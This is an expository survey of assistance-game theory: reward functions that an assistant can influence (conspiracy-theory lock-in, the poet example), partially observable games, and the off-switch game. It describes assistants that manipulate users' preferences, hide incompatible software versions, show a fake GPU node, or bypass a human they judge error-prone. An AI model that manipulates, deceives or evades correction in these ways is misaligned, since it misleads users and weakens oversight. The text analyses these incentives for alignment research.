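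The remedy of maximising the initial reward function fails in an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. Left alone, he will not pursue poetry, but his assistant can motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. His initial reward function scores a life of poetry highly, so an assistant that maximises it encourages him to become a poet and keeps encouraging him afterwards. His new reward function scores each step as a poet at −10, so after 100 steps he has lost 1,000 points by his own current judgement.

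Here the assistant changes the human's reward function because it pursues the original one. It cannot bring about the state of the world he wanted without also changing his state of mind. Since the score of −10 could be any negative number, the initial-reward objective can be arbitrarily bad when measured by real-time reward.

A more artificial example shows the same effect with all the numbers filled in. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than his target, so he drinks one and rates his situation at −1. The assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His situation then scores 0 by his initial target, up from −1, but −5 by his new target and new anxiety.

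### Reward lock-in

An assistant that optimizes a fixed reward function can also keep the person from changing. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the assistant learns his reward function. The assistant keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his natural state by chance, it influences him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Updating the reward function from time to time may not help, because once locked in, Bob will say that he wants to stay as he is.

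Lock-in can occur even when the assistant does not maximise anything. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a user with values V, an assistant with an estimate M of those values, and the values E that best suit current social conditions. At each step, M moves a fraction λ of the way toward V. V moves a fraction α toward M and a fraction w toward E, with further terms for random exploration and the influence of friends.

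The assistant's estimate comes from the user's past, so it holds the user back. Suppose E moves at a steady speed v, everyone has the same values and nobody explores at random. M then settles v/λ behind V. For V to keep up with E, the pull forward must equal v plus the drag from the assistant, so the user trails E by

(v/w)(1 + α/λ).

Without the assistant, the gap would be v/w. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it is three times as large. A faster-learning assistant (higher λ) or a less influential one (lower α) reduces the gap.

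Users in the model may not notice the problem. They rely on the assistant more when M is close to V, regardless of how far both are from E. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". Using analysis and simulation, they conclude that a fixed strength of influence can lock people into outdated values, and that assistants should adapt that strength.

This conclusion follows from the model's assumptions, and Tomašev and colleagues do not claim to have measured these dynamics in a real population. In the model, E is also the right set of values by definition, because utility falls as values move away from it. A person who resisted a harmful new norm would therefore appear in the model to be suffering from lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that such resistance can be morally necessary and say they are not making ethical prescriptions.

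### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an assistant in a DR-MDP. For each objective, the table below shows what the assistant maximises in expectation and what it then does with Bob, who starts in his natural state, and with the poet. The horizon is at least three steps.

| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Bob | The poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ_t r_t(θ_t) | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
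| Final | Σ_t r_t(θ_H) | Influences him | Influences him until the last step |
| Initial | Σ_t r_t(θ_0) | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Natural-shift | Σ_t Σ_θ p_t(θ) r_t(θ) | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
| Constrained | Σ_t r_t(θ_t), without changing the natural reward evolution | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | r_t(θ_t), for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Influences him |
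| Privileged | Σ_t r_t(θ*), for one chosen θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable | No single sum (explained below) | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

If θ never changes, seven of these eight objectives have the same optimal policies. The current, initial, final and natural reward parameters are all the same, the constraint has no effect, and the only sensible choice of θ* is the human's own θ. The myopic objective still differs because it ignores later steps. The static θ of the 2016 game therefore keeps the assistant's evidence up to date and also makes it unnecessary to choose between these seven objectives.

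With real-time reward, the assistant can score higher by making the person easier to please. This kind of reward is still appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. Recommendation systems that maximise engagement over time come close to using real-time reward.

Final reward uses the person's judgment in hindsight, because people often understand what they wanted only after seeing how things turned out. But this objective ignores what the person wanted earlier, so the assistant can score well by changing the person into someone who approves of what it did. With Bob, one step is enough. Showing him conspiracy theories leaves an influenced Bob who scores that step at 100, whereas doing nothing leaves a natural Bob who scores it at 10. Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to this objective, since raters judge a response after it has affected them.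 The comparison requires each rater to return to the same state of mind before reading the next response.

The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in without rewarding influence. Its weight p_t(θ) is the probability that the human would have had reward parameter θ at step t if the assistant had done nothing. Her standards can therefore develop, but only as they would have anyway. An assistant gets no credit for helping someone become wiser than she would have been without it. The objective also doesn't protect the poet. He would have kept his ambition if the assistant had done nothing, so for him the natural-shift and initial objectives are the same.

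The constrained objective maximises real-time reward without allowing any influence. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves inaction as the only option. The constraint would also rule out effective tutors and therapy chatbots, because their purpose is to change people.

Under the myopic objective, the assistant considers only the present step, so it cannot gain by influencing the person who will judge later steps. It can still change people by accident or for an immediate reward, as it does with the poet. If Bob is already influenced, it keeps him that way.

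Privileged reward evaluates every step by one fixed θ*, perhaps that of a calm and well-informed version of the human. If θ* is the right choice, this objective needs no improvement, but someone has to choose θ*. Even an assistant that optimises for a good θ* may move the human away from it, as the poet's assistant does when θ* is the poet's initial ambition.

The last objective, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, allows influence when every possible self would accept it. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected sum of r_t(θ) under policy π. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

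EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

The assistant must pick a Pareto-efficient policy from those that pass this test, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for some θ. The assistant doesn't need to compare one self's points with another's.

This works well for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and the present Taylor all think either is better than staying stuck, so the assistant may encourage either one. But for Bob, each act of influence lowers natural Bob's total by 110, so only inaction passes. Diana has the same numbers, so her trainer must leave her on the couch.

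The test is not neutral between selves either, because any self can veto a departure from inaction but not inaction itself. Influenced Bob scores inaction at −100 per step, but this score does not affect the test's result because inaction is the baseline.

Besides these eight objectives, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing a choice should take a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. With Bob's numbers, if natural Bob's ratings get weight w at every step and influenced Bob's get 1 − w, influence is better when 200(1 − w) > 110w, or w < 20/31 (about 0.65), so whoever sets w decides whether Bob should be influenced. Carroll and colleagues add that if the weights change at each new decision, even reasonable weights could produce inconsistent plans.

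Carroll and colleagues judge that each of the eight objectives goes wrong in at least one simple case. Their comparison does not prove that every possible objective must. They say that their labels of desirable and undesirable behaviour are normative, and that readers may disagree.

### Long horizons and short ones

Bob's assistant leaves him alone when it looks only one or two steps ahead, so shortening the horizon is a possible solution. Carroll and colleagues prove that a long horizon can lead an optimal assistant to change the human's reward function. Their theorem covers finite DR-MDPs with deterministic transitions and two reward functions, where the human starts with one and a certain action gives her the other permanently. Suppose that after the change, some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward than any policy can earn without the change. Then, if the horizon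 is long enough, every optimal policy makes the change.

The proof compares a one-off loss of reward with a recurring gain. The assistant needs a fixed number of steps to reach the point of influence and exert it, so the loss is limited. The gain afterwards grows in proportion to the horizon and eventually exceeds that loss. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his natural state when left alone, but the same comparison applies, with influence gaining 90 points per step against a fixed loss of 200.

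The theorem's condition is easy to meet because it only requires that the human would give higher ratings after the change. That could be true of someone whom a machine has manipulated into having low standards, or of someone who has recovered from depression. The theorem can be used to determine when influence is optimal under real-time reward, but not whether the influence is good.

A system that looks only one step ahead chooses clickbait, which gets a high reward immediately but makes users disillusioned with later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon can take those later losses into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also allow a system to discover strategies that take time, such as getting users addicted.

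The best horizon for avoiding influence can be hard to predict. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence earns −10 points in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, continuing below zero. Influence is impossible at a horizon of one step, possible but suboptimal from two to five steps, optimal from six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen onwards. In another example, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one.

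Designers may also be wrong about how far ahead their system optimizes. A video recommender might choose each item by predicting how long the user's whole session will last. If engineers repeatedly retrain the predictor on data from the latest version, the process is a form of policy iteration, a standard method for finding the best long-term policy. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find, even though it appears myopic because it makes one choice at a time and does no planning.

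*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows that the human's foresight also matters when users try to steer an engagement-driven algorithm. Each user has a reflective side, which decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive side, which decides for how long. In the main case, one kind of content is tempting and the other is more rewarding for some users. The algorithm optimizes for long engagement, so it offers these users the tempting kind unless they refuse it often enough. If tempting items hold such a user for 30 minutes on average and rewarding ones for 10, she must turn down more than two in three tempting items to be shown the rewarding kind, losing whatever small reward the refused items carry.

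This effort benefits users only over time. Shirali shows that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who plan further ahead than this can steer the algorithm toward their interests, while the algorithm steers the others toward its objective. The critical horizon can be long, but it becomes much shorter if users can signal disinterest with a little extra effort, such as one more click.

The users' interests stay fixed throughout a session, so these results concern inconsistent behaviour, not changing rewards. Teaching is burdensome in Shirali's model mainly because the algorithm maximises engagement for its own sake. A CIRL assistant shares the human's reward, but one that inferred θ from time spent would still make the same mistake as this algorithm, and could mistake a conflict within a person for a change in what she wants.

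### What has to be decided before the game begins

The theorems about the 2016 game still hold under their assumption that θ is static. In a workshop abstract, Carroll and colleagues call the current approach to alignment "ill-posed" because it leaves open which self the assistant should serve and which kinds of influence are acceptable. Here the problem is ill-posed because its statement is missing U, the rule for scoring a complete history. Choosing U is a normative decision, and the game has no defined payoff until that decision is made.

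Once someone has chosen U, the theorem about MDPs provides a fixed reward that both players could in principle share, but a cooperative game also needs a human who acts on that reward. If U is the real-time objective, then over ten steps natural Bob should welcome the first conspiracy theory, because influenced Bob's later ratings will more than make up for it, but he would refuse it. When θ changes, the human is more like a series of players with different payoffs than like one player. CIRL's optimal policy pair would require all of them to accept U, including those whose wishes it overrides. Carroll and colleagues avoid this difficulty by giving the human no actions, so extending the cooperative game to influenceable rewards would require an account of how each of these players would act.

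People may have one true reward function and only appear to change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that it is better to explain behaviour by fixed tastes and changing circumstances. If so, θ is static and the original game applies. Carroll and colleagues answer that even if a true reward function exists, an assistant has no reliable way to find it, because it would need either a correct model of every bias in human feedback or a human who gives unbiased feedback. They consider both unrealistic. Designers will therefore have to deal with apparent changes in reward, though the argument does not settle whether the underlying preferences change.

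Asking people which changes to themselves they would welcome might resolve some cases. In a DR-MDP, R_θ assigns rewards to actions and world states and has no separate term for becoming a different person, so the poet cannot say that he would rather give up his ambition than become someone who hates his life. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences about preferences. This would help when a person's present and future selves agree about whether a change is welcome, but natural Bob and influenced Bob might disagree about that too.

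Kanwal and Tran go further and argue that alignment should govern how preferences form. They treat preferences as layered, from momentary wants to lasting values, and describe alignment as a control problem, that of controlling the path those preferences take. They propose that the path should remain coherent, grounded in good information and free of manipulation, that the person should be able to endorse it on reflection, and that it should leave the person more capable under uncertainty. Their evidence from psychology and economics supports the claim that preferences change through interaction, but their standards for judging the change are proposals, and each still requires a decision. For example, anyone applying a test of reflective endorsement has to decide whether natural or influenced Bob does the reflecting.

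Carroll and colleagues are nonetheless cautiously optimistic. People do not agree on a theory of how to help someone whose wishes change, yet friends, teachers and doctors generally manage to help in ways that others find acceptable. Societies also make collective decisions despite theorems showing that no method of combining people's preferences has every desirable property. An assistant might likewise make acceptable trade-offs even if no one knows the optimal ones.

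The comparison with human helpers is encouraging but imperfect, because a teacher does not search through every possible way of changing a student to find the one that will produce the highest ratings. An optimal policy in a DR-MDP is the result of such a search, which is how Bob's assistant arrives at conspiracy theories. To help people as a good teacher does, an assistant would need limits on its influence that do not come from the objective it maximises, and the paper does not specify those limits.

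## Theory: a world that neither side fully sees

An assistant that runs commands on a remote machine may see error messages that its user never reads, and the user may know things about her project that aren't in any file. The 2016 game leaves out such cases. Emmons and colleagues include them in their partially observable assistance game (POAG) and ask whether an assistant that completely shares the human's reward could still have a reason to restrict what she sees. In some games, the pair can do as well as possible only if the assistant does this.

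### What each player sees

A POAG has every part of the 2016 game and three more:

- Ω_H, the observations that the human can receive.
- Ω_A, the observations that the assistant can receive.
- O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), the probability that the human observes o_H and the assistant observes o_A when their actions lead to state s′.

The players now learn about the state and each other's actions only through their observations. Each player acts on its own past observations and actions, and the human also knows θ. If both players' observations always include the state and both actions, the game is CIRL again.

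O depends on the assistant's action, so the assistant can change what the human sees without changing anything else in the world. The assistant, as well as the human, can now have private information, meaning observations that the other player cannot infer from its own.

### Why planning becomes so hard

In a POAG, the human has not seen what the assistant has seen, so each player needs beliefs about the other's beliefs. A single decision-maker does not need such beliefs because its own history contains all the information in the system about the state, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains. With two players and private observations, neither player's history contains all of that information.

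The coordinator from the 2016 proof can still be used, because it comes from a general method in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). But the table it gives each player now needs an entry for every sequence of private observations the player might have had, so the table grows at each step.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) gives the number of possible policies for one player as |A|^(|Ω|^T), where A is the set of actions, Ω the set of observations and T the number of steps. With two actions and two observations, a player has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible policies over five steps and 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) over ten.

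*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows that there is no fast alternative to checking every policy in the general case. The proof uses a tiling puzzle, in which the task is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled with given types of square tile, following rules about which types may lie side by side. Since n is written in binary, a short description can specify an enormous grid.

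Bernstein and colleagues turn the tiling puzzle into a game for two players with a shared reward. Two cells are picked at random, and each player sees one of them and names a tile for it. The players lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell, clashing tiles for neighbouring cells, or the wrong tile for the corner. Neither player knows the other's cell, so they can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if both answer from the same complete, legal tiling. Finding a strategy that never loses a point is therefore as hard as solving the puzzle. If both players could see both cells, they would only need two tiles that fit.

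The puzzle is complete for NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions can be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that Dec-POMDPs provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. POAGs are as general as two-player Dec-POMDPs, so they are just as hard. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* shows that the problem in general stays NEXP-complete even when players can signal through their actions.

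These are worst-case results, and some POAGs are small enough to solve by hand. Emmons and colleagues add that choosing what to show can be easy even in a hard environment. For example, working out which software packages are compatible may take a lot of computation, but deciding whether to hide the incompatible ones may not.

### Comparing two views of the world

To say that an act hides something, we need to compare what the human sees after it with what she would have seen after a different act. Emmons and colleagues use a comparison that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the 1950s. A signal here is a rule that gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Signal Q is a *garbling* of signal P if someone could turn an observation from P into one from Q by a possibly random procedure that requires no further knowledge of the state. For example, a temperature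 rounded to the nearest degree is a garbling of the same temperature rounded to a tenth, because anyone can do the extra rounding. P is strictly more informative than Q if Q is a garbling of P but P is not a garbling of Q.

Blackwell's theorem, as stated in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026), is that Q is a garbling of P exactly when every Bayesian decision-maker can do at least as well with P as with Q in every decision problem. One direction is easy to see. If Q is a garbling of P, someone with P can garble it herself and then do whatever she would have done with Q.

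Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked in this way. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's rain cannot be turned into a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, or vice versa, and different people will prefer different ones. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) aims to relax this limitation.

An act by the assistant is *observation-interfering* if some other act would have the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward, but would give the human a strictly more informative observation whatever she does. Requiring equal effects excludes cases where the assistant has to choose between informing the human and getting something done. A policy interferes at the act level if it ever assigns such an act positive probability.

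The definition ignores what the human already knows, so it gives odd results in some cases. If she already knows which version of Linux she is running, an assistant that keeps her from seeing the version number again may count as interfering, although she loses nothing. If the assistant can show her either the version number or something new and useful, but not both, showing the version number does not count as interfering, because neither signal is a garbling of the other. Emmons and colleagues consider these defects minor because their examples contain no redundant observations.

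### An assistant that reveals errors

In the first example, the assistant tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors, on a remote machine where logging is off. It can leave logging off, so the human sees nothing, or turn it on first, so she sees whether the installation worked. The installation works half the time either way. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which gives a reward of +1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it is not. Doing nothing gives 0.

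Without the log, running the experiment is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −0.5, so she does nothing and gets 0. With the log, she runs it only after a success and gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 on average. The assistant receives the same reward, so in the optimal policy pair it switches logging on and exposes its own failures. RLHF can instead give an assistant an incentive to hide errors from the people who rate the results.

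Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal policy pair involves no interference at the act level. The proof takes any optimal pair and replaces each interfering act with its more informative alternative. The human can then garble the better observation herself and carry on as before. She knows everything the assistant has observed, so she knows when it would have interfered and which garbling to apply. If the garbling is random, she must also act consistently with its earlier results, which takes an extra step in the proof. The new pair earns the same reward without the interference.

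### An assistant that hides software versions

The argument fails when the assistant knows something that the human does not. In the second example, the human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. Some of the ten versions are available, some are compatible with the other software on the machine, and at least one is always both. The assistant can see which versions are compatible but not which are available. Before the list appears, it can suppress any subset of the versions, which gives it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible acts. All of these except suppressing nothing interfere with her observations. She then picks a version, and both players get 1 if it is available and compatible and 0 otherwise.

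If the assistant suppresses exactly the incompatible versions, everything left on the list will work. The human can pick any of them and is certain to get 1. If the assistant shows her everything, she has no way to tell the compatible versions from the others. In the formal version of the example, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely as long as at least one version is both. Her chance of picking a good one is then

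½(1 − 2⁻¹⁰) / (1 − (3/4)¹⁰) ≈ 0.53.

The numerator is the chance that at least one version is available and the one she picks is compatible, and the denominator is the chance that at least one version is both available and compatible.

Every optimal policy pair in this game therefore involves interference, but the form can differ. The assistant could also suppress version 1 every time, even when it is compatible, if the human knew to choose version 1 whenever the list was empty. At least one version must work, so an empty list would mean that version 1 does. This pair also earns 1 every time, but it requires the human and the assistant to share a private convention about what an empty list means.

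Hiding only the incompatible versions requires no agreed code. The human can take the list at face value and pick from it, as she would if nobody had touched it. Emmons and colleagues call this "observing naively". It makes the example more worrying than one that depends on an elaborate convention, because an ordinary user would behave this way without being told anything.

The earlier proof fails here because the human cannot do the garbling herself. If she were given the full list, she would have to cross out the incompatible versions, and only the assistant knows which ones they are.

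### Single acts and whole policies

The human does better with the shortened list than with the full one, but this doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, because the full list is not more informative once she knows the assistant's policy. Suppressing versions 3 and 8, considered alone, gives her less information about which versions are available. But if she knows that the assistant suppresses every incompatible version, she can infer that the remaining ones are compatible, which she could never learn from the full list.

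The comparison must therefore be between policies. A policy interferes at the policy level if the assistant could follow a different rule at some step that has the same effect on the state and the reward but leaves a human who knows which rule is in use strictly better informed. If the assistant shows every version, the human learns from the list which versions are available. If it hides incompatible versions, she learns which are both available and compatible. Neither signal is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem does not rank them. Someone counting the available versions would prefer the first policy, and someone who wants a working installation would prefer the second.

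Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal policy pair with no interference at the policy level. The idea is again that the human can garble a better signal herself. But there are infinitely many policies, so each improvement might allow another. To rule this out, they measure how uncertain the human is about the state using entropy, a standard measure of the spread of a probability distribution. At each step they choose, from the policies that are still optimal, the one that gives her the lowest expected entropy. A minimum exists because the set of optimal policies is closed and bounded. Any strictly more informative policy would give lower entropy, so none can exist.

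A policy chosen in this way may still consist of acts that would individually count as interference. Suppose the human's thermometer shows a random number between −20 and 0 when it is cold and between 0 and 40 when it is warm. The assistant has better information about the temperature and can overwrite the display. If it always replaces the number with its own estimate, it destroys the original reading each time, but a human who knows about the policy learns more about the temperature than she would have from the original reading.

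More information never hurts a single decision-maker, and the result extends this rule to two decision-makers who share a reward. Earlier results of this kind covered games in which everyone moves once, at the same time. The rule can fail when the players don't share a reward. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a game between a defender and an attacker in which an AI that informs the defender lowers her equilibrium payoff from 3 to 2. The AI reveals the state because this helps her at that point in the game, but an attacker who expects her to be informed can behave differently from the start.

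*Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation* (2026) shows that a sender and a receiver with aligned payoffs reach an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything it knows. The sender in such a model has a signal for passing on this information, whereas the assistant in the software example can do so only through the list.

### Hiding options to learn what the human wants

Interference can also lead the human to reveal information. In the third example, she chooses one of two nodes (machines) on a computing cluster. A node may be built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a CPU may come from AMD or Intel. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and only a little about AMD versus Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. It watches her choose and later has to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her. A good choice is worth 1 if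 the human makes it and 10 if the assistant does.

Suppose both nodes on offer are CPU nodes, one from AMD and one from Intel. If she sees this and picks her favourite, the assistant learns which manufacturer she prefers but not whether she prefers CPU or GPU nodes, which is what matters later. If the assistant instead makes one of the nodes look like a GPU node, she follows her strong preference between the two types, and the assistant learns which type to choose for her.

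If the two preferences are independent and each is equally likely to go either way, an honest display gives her 1 now and an average of 5 from the assistant's later guess, for an expected total of 6. With the false display, she gets her preferred manufacturer only half the time, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the assistant's later choice is worth the full 10, for an expected total of 10.5.

The assistant has no private information here, so an optimal pair without interference must exist. In one such pair, the human sees two CPU nodes and picks the first if she prefers GPUs in general and the second if she prefers CPUs. This also earns 10.5, but she would have to ignore what she thinks of the two nodes in front of her, and the assistant would have to know what each choice stands for. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They define a human who "acts naively" as one who takes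 the best immediate reward when her choice has no effect on the state. In their example, every optimal pair has either a human who does not act naively or an assistant that interferes at both the policy level and the act level.

Their doubt about codes is reasonable for a new user, but less so for someone who has worked with the same assistant for years. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that players can learn such a code through repeated play, but their guarantees need a very large number of rounds. In practice, a person choosing a node is more likely to pick the one she likes than to follow a code.

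### Free communication and its price

In both examples with interference, one player knows something useful and has no ordinary way to tell the other. Emmons and colleagues therefore add a communication channel that can carry all of the sender's private information. If the assistant can send messages to the human, some optimal pair has no act-level interference. In that pair, the assistant reports everything it observes, so it has no private information left and the earlier proof applies. In the software example, it would show the full list and note which versions are compatible.

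A channel from the assistant to the human does not help in the cluster example, because only the human has the missing information. With channels in both directions, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the human takes her observations at face value and picks what she likes, and the assistant interferes at neither level. She can tell the assistant that she prefers GPUs, so she no longer has to communicate this through her choice of node.

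Communication also makes planning easier. Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, show that free communication reduces the complexity of finding a team's best strategy from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, the same as for a single decision-maker with a partial view. They assume that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that everyone on the team knows this.

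Emmons and colleagues do not expect such channels in practice, because reading and writing messages takes a person time and effort, and the two sides will sometimes misunderstand each other. How much this matters depends on the example.

In the software example, even a tiny penalty for reading the note brings the interference back. Hiding the incompatible versions already earns the maximum reward of 1. Showing the full list with a note also earns 1 if reading the note carries no penalty, so the theorem holds, but only because the two options tie. If reading the note lowers the human's reward by c, the honest pair gets at most 1 when no note is needed and less than 1 on average, while hiding still earns 1. Misunderstanding has the same effect. If the human misreads the note with probability ε and then picks at random from the list, her expected reward falls to about 1 − 0.47ε.

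With the cluster, if the human can state her preference without losing any reward, she also gets the CPU node she likes, and the total is 1 + 10 = 11, against 10.5 with the false display. She should therefore prefer to say what she wants as long as doing so lowers her total by less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues explain why the assistant doesn't just ask by pointing to cases with many decisions, where constant questions would be a burden. That is a good reason not to ask about everything, but one answer about GPUs could serve for many later decisions, which would spread the burden of asking over all of them.

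Hiding does so well in the software example partly because the assistant knows exactly what the human wants. Formally, Θ contains a single value. Suppose instead that with probability q she wants the complete list, perhaps to report which versions are on offer, and that a shortened list is then worth 0 to her and a complete one worth 1. If the assistant cannot tell which case it is in, the expected rewards are:

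| Assistant's policy | Expected reward | With q = 0.1 and c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Show everything, no note | 0.53 + 0.47q | 0.58 |
| Hide incompatible versions | 1 − q | 0.90 |
| Show everything, with a note | 1 − c | 0.98 |

Adding the note is better than hiding information whenever the note's penalty is smaller than the probability that the human needs the information the assistant would otherwise hide. So the assistant's uncertainty about θ, which is the reason for having an assistance game, is also a reason to inform the human instead of filtering what she sees.

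Agents can also communicate too much. Pynadath and Tambe analysed STEAM, an existing system for coordinating teams of software agents, and found that it sent more messages than were worthwhile in many kinds of task. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) find that extra communication never lowers the best achievable reward but can make an assistant defer to the human less.

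Emmons and colleagues identify another motive for interference, which arises when the human makes errors in choosing. This motive can exist even if neither player has private information.

### Interference and deception

Emmons and colleagues use the word "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy will not be wrong on average. Interference can make her less certain, but her beliefs will still be calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the things she considers 70 per cent likely are true. To show this, they treat the assistant as part of her environment. If she knows how the game works and what the assistant does after each sequence of observations, the assistant is one more random process between the world and her screen, and she can apply Bayes' rule to what she sees. The same holds if the assistant changes its policy between games, provided she knows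 its first policy and the rule by which it changes.

In the software example, what she believes about missing versions depends on whether she knows the policy. If she does, she knows that a missing version may be unavailable, incompatible or both. Of the four equally likely combinations for any one version, three keep it off the list, and the version is available in one of those three. She should therefore put a probability of 1/3 on a missing version being available. If she instead assumes that the list shows every available version, she puts the probability at 0. Her choice is just as good, but her belief is false, and nothing will correct it because every version she tries works.

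In the cluster example, the assistant displays a GPU node that does not exist. A human who doesn't know that it does this has been deceived in the ordinary sense, even if the deception serves her interests. If she does know, she still has no reason to change her choice, because it is part of an optimal pair and therefore a best response to the false display.

Knowing that the assistant is optimal is generally not enough for her, because a game can have several optimal pairs. An assistant that always suppresses version 1 is optimal with a partner who knows the code, but a user who doesn't know the code will sometimes face an empty list and not know what to do.

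Emmons and colleagues offer a weaker condition, under which the human needs only a prior over the policies that the assistant might have. Her beliefs will then be calibrated if that prior is. To see what this requires, suppose that some assistants report truthfully whether the CUDA installation worked, while others always report a success, and let p be the share of truthful ones. After a report of success, the chance that the software is really there is

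(1/2) / (p/2 + (1 − p)) = 1/(2 − p).

Running the experiment is worthwhile only if this chance is above 2/3, which requires p to be above 1/2. A human who thinks p is 0.9 will put the chance at 91 per cent and go ahead. If p is really 0.2, the chance is only 56 per cent. Her wrong prior about assistants has then made her overconfident about the world, and she loses a third of a point on average each time she runs the experiment.

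Even with a correct prior, her confidence is calibrated only on average across all assistants. With p = 0.6, she should be 71 per cent confident after a report of success, but the right figure is 100 per cent if her assistant is truthful and 50 per cent if it is the other kind. She can learn from experience, since a single failed experiment after a report of success would show her that she has the other kind. But experience can't help when the hidden facts never affect the outcomes of her choices, as with the list of versions.

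Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let the user override it. For the software list, a single standing notice that incompatible versions are hidden would save adding a note to every list. The human could then infer that a missing version has a one-in-three chance of being available, and ask for the complete list on days when she needs it.

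## Theory: when an assistant should accept being switched off

A robot that has to fetch coffee cannot do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to keep people away from its off switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself. An assistant in a CIRL game is in a different position because it does not fully know the reward it serves, and the human's decision to switch it off is evidence about that reward. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a small game and shows when the assistant gains by leaving the switch alone. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The results below concern the incentives of an optimal assistant, which may differ from the behaviour of a trained system.

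### One action and an off switch

The assistant is considering a single action. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the assistant has only a belief about it. The assistant has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for a reward of U.
- It can drop the action and switch itself off, for a reward of 0.
- It can defer, which means telling her what it plans to do and waiting. She then lets it go ahead, for a reward of U, or switches it off, for a reward of 0.

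Suppose U is +4 or −6 with equal probability. Acting at once is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × (−6) = −1, and dropping the action is worth 0. If the assistant defers, a rational human allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −6, so deferring is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2.

Deferring beats dropping the action by 2 because it keeps the good outcome, and beats acting at once by 3 because it avoids the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the incentive to defer as the smaller of these two margins. They prove that when the human is rational, this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Even if the assistant is 99 per cent sure that the action is worth +4, deferring is worth 3.96 and acting at once is worth 3.90.

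The gain from waiting depends on how the human's decision is related to U. Suppose instead that a random event, such as a lightning strike, determines whether the assistant goes ahead, and that it goes ahead with probability q whatever the value of U. Waiting is then worth −q in the example, which is never better than dropping the action. An assistant therefore has no reason to wait for its user's decisions if it treats them as random interruptions.

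The assistant also has no reason to wait if it is certain of U. Deferring gives the same result as the assistant's own best choice if the human is perfectly rational, and a worse result on average if the human might make a relevant mistake. An assistant that takes its reward function for granted therefore has an incentive to bypass any user who is not perfectly rational.

### When the human makes mistakes

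Now let the human choose wrongly with probability ε, whichever value U has. Deferring is worth

½ × 4(1 − ε) + ½ × (−6)ε = 2 − 5ε,

which is positive only while ε is below 0.4. Above that, the assistant should drop the action without asking.

If the action is instead worth +6 or −4, acting at once is worth 1 and deferring is worth 3 − 5ε. The threshold is again ε = 0.4, but above it the assistant should now act without asking. An unreliable human can therefore make an assistant timid or disobedient, depending on whether the action looks good on average.

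A confident assistant tolerates fewer mistakes. The table returns to the action worth +4 or −6 and varies the assistant's belief:

| Probability of +4 | Act at once | Defer to an error-free human | Deferring is best if ε is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | 2.00 | 40% |
| 95% | 3.50 | 3.80 | 7.3% |
| 99% | 3.90 | 3.96 | 1.5% |

An assistant that keeps learning about the human's reward will therefore move down this table and have less reason to defer. Sometimes this is what we want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

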